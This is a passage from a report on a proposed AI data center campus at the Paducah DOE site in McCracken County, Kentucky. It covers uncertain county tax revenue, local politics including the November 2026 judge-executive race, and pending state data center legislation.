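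McCracken County and Brookfield do not appear to have announced a bond or an agreement on payments. Because DOE would keep the land, the county could not take title to the whole campus, but it might be able to buy the equipment and lease it back. Bailey thinks such deals are unlikely in Kentucky while data centers are so unpopular. An agreement that guaranteed minimum payments, whatever the courts decide about manufacturing, could protect the county. The county would need to sign it before construction starts, while it still has some bargaining power.

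### Supporters and critics

At the July announcement, supporters made national as well as local arguments. Representative Andy Barr, a Republican who had lobbied for the project, compared the site's role in the Cold War with a new AI race against China, according to WKMS. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told site workers that the country needed to build big things, bring jobs back and raise wages, according to Kentucky Living's *Storied site gains modern mission*.

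Clymer predicted "tremendous wealth" for the county, with lower taxes and more services. In January, county officials had discussed using revenue from the site's new projects to cut a tax on insurance premiums. The AI campus could eventually pay for such a cut, but nobody has guaranteed the revenue. The campus will bring in little before 2028 and could bring in much less than expected if the exemptions apply.

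Mayor George Bray called the project a "generational opportunity." Kentucky's Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, complained that he had been left out of the planning, according to *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project* (James, 2026). Informing him earlier would have been sensible, because state agencies will have to rule on the power agreement and the gas plant's air permit. In late August, Beshear said data centers did not need incentives and that he would support rolling those incentives back.

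The most organized local criticism has come from Protect McCracken County, the residents' group that wants an independent study. The group is mainly concerned about the Superfund site, while the think tank's objection is about tax. Neither criticism rules out supporting a data center at Paducah on better terms.

### The November 2026 election

That fall, Clymer, the Republican incumbent, sought a third term as judge-executive against Bray, who ran as an independent. Danielle Guminski, a nurse practitioner, joined the race as a write-in candidate (Operle, 2026, *2026 McCracken County Judge-Executive general election*).

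At a chamber of commerce forum on October 1, the two main candidates argued over who could better manage the coming growth, according to West Kentucky Star's *Clymer and Bray face off at Paducah Chamber Forum*. Clymer stressed his experience and the county's finances. Bray cited his business career and accused Clymer of losing the county commissioners' trust. Bray also attributed his absence from the board of the Paducah Area Community Reuse Organization to political gamesmanship, while Clymer said Bray's term had ended and the vote to replace him was unanimous.

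Two of their disputes could affect the campus. Clymer called annexation by the city the biggest source of conflict between the two governments. The campus site is well outside Paducah, and annexing land near it could change who collects some of the taxes. The candidates also discussed the Triple Rail site, a tract just north of the plant that Clymer wants to market together with the DOE projects. Bray said a steel company had just dropped plans to build there because part of the land was in a floodplain.

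On November 3, Clymer beat Bray by 12,677 votes to 7,558, according to West Kentucky Star's *Clymer re-elected as McCracken Judge-executive over Bray*. That was 63% of the votes for the two men. All three county commissioners on the ballot ran unopposed. The result is a poor measure of support for the AI campus, because both leading candidates backed it and argued mainly about leadership.

Elsewhere in Kentucky, where races offered a clearer choice, candidates who opposed data centers did well near several proposed projects, according to Sonka (2026), in *Data centers loomed large in local elections*. McCracken County might have voted differently, because many families there have worked at the enrichment plant and the campus would be on federal land with an industrial past. No public poll of county residents appears to have tested this.

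### State laws under discussion

A legislative task force studied AI in the second half of 2025 and spent much of its time on data centers. That November it recommended that lawmakers consider minimum requirements for where data centers can go, along with policies on their water and power use, according to WKMS (2025). The 2026 legislature passed no such rules, and a bill to protect electricity customers died on the last day of the session, according to Route Fifty's *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026).

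Some local governments then imposed their own temporary bans on new data centers. In June, a Louisville committee put off a proposed six-month ban because the committee's chair saw a ban as a last resort. A county ban at Paducah would have little force on DOE's land, though it could affect power equipment on private property.

Lawmakers plan to try again in 2027 to pass a data center bill, and one legislator is drafting what observers expect to be the leading proposal, according to James (2026), in *Kentucky lawmakers expect to take another shot at a data center bill*. Some lawmakers have also suggested repealing the sales tax exemption. A repeal might need a three-fifths majority in each chamber, which Kentucky's constitution requires in odd-numbered years for bills that raise revenue.

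New siting rules might not apply to a campus on federal land, but changes to tax or electricity law probably would. McCracken County would benefit most from a law stating clearly that data centers are not manufacturers. If lawmakers leave the question to the courts, the county may not know how much of the promised revenue it can keep until after the first computers are running.
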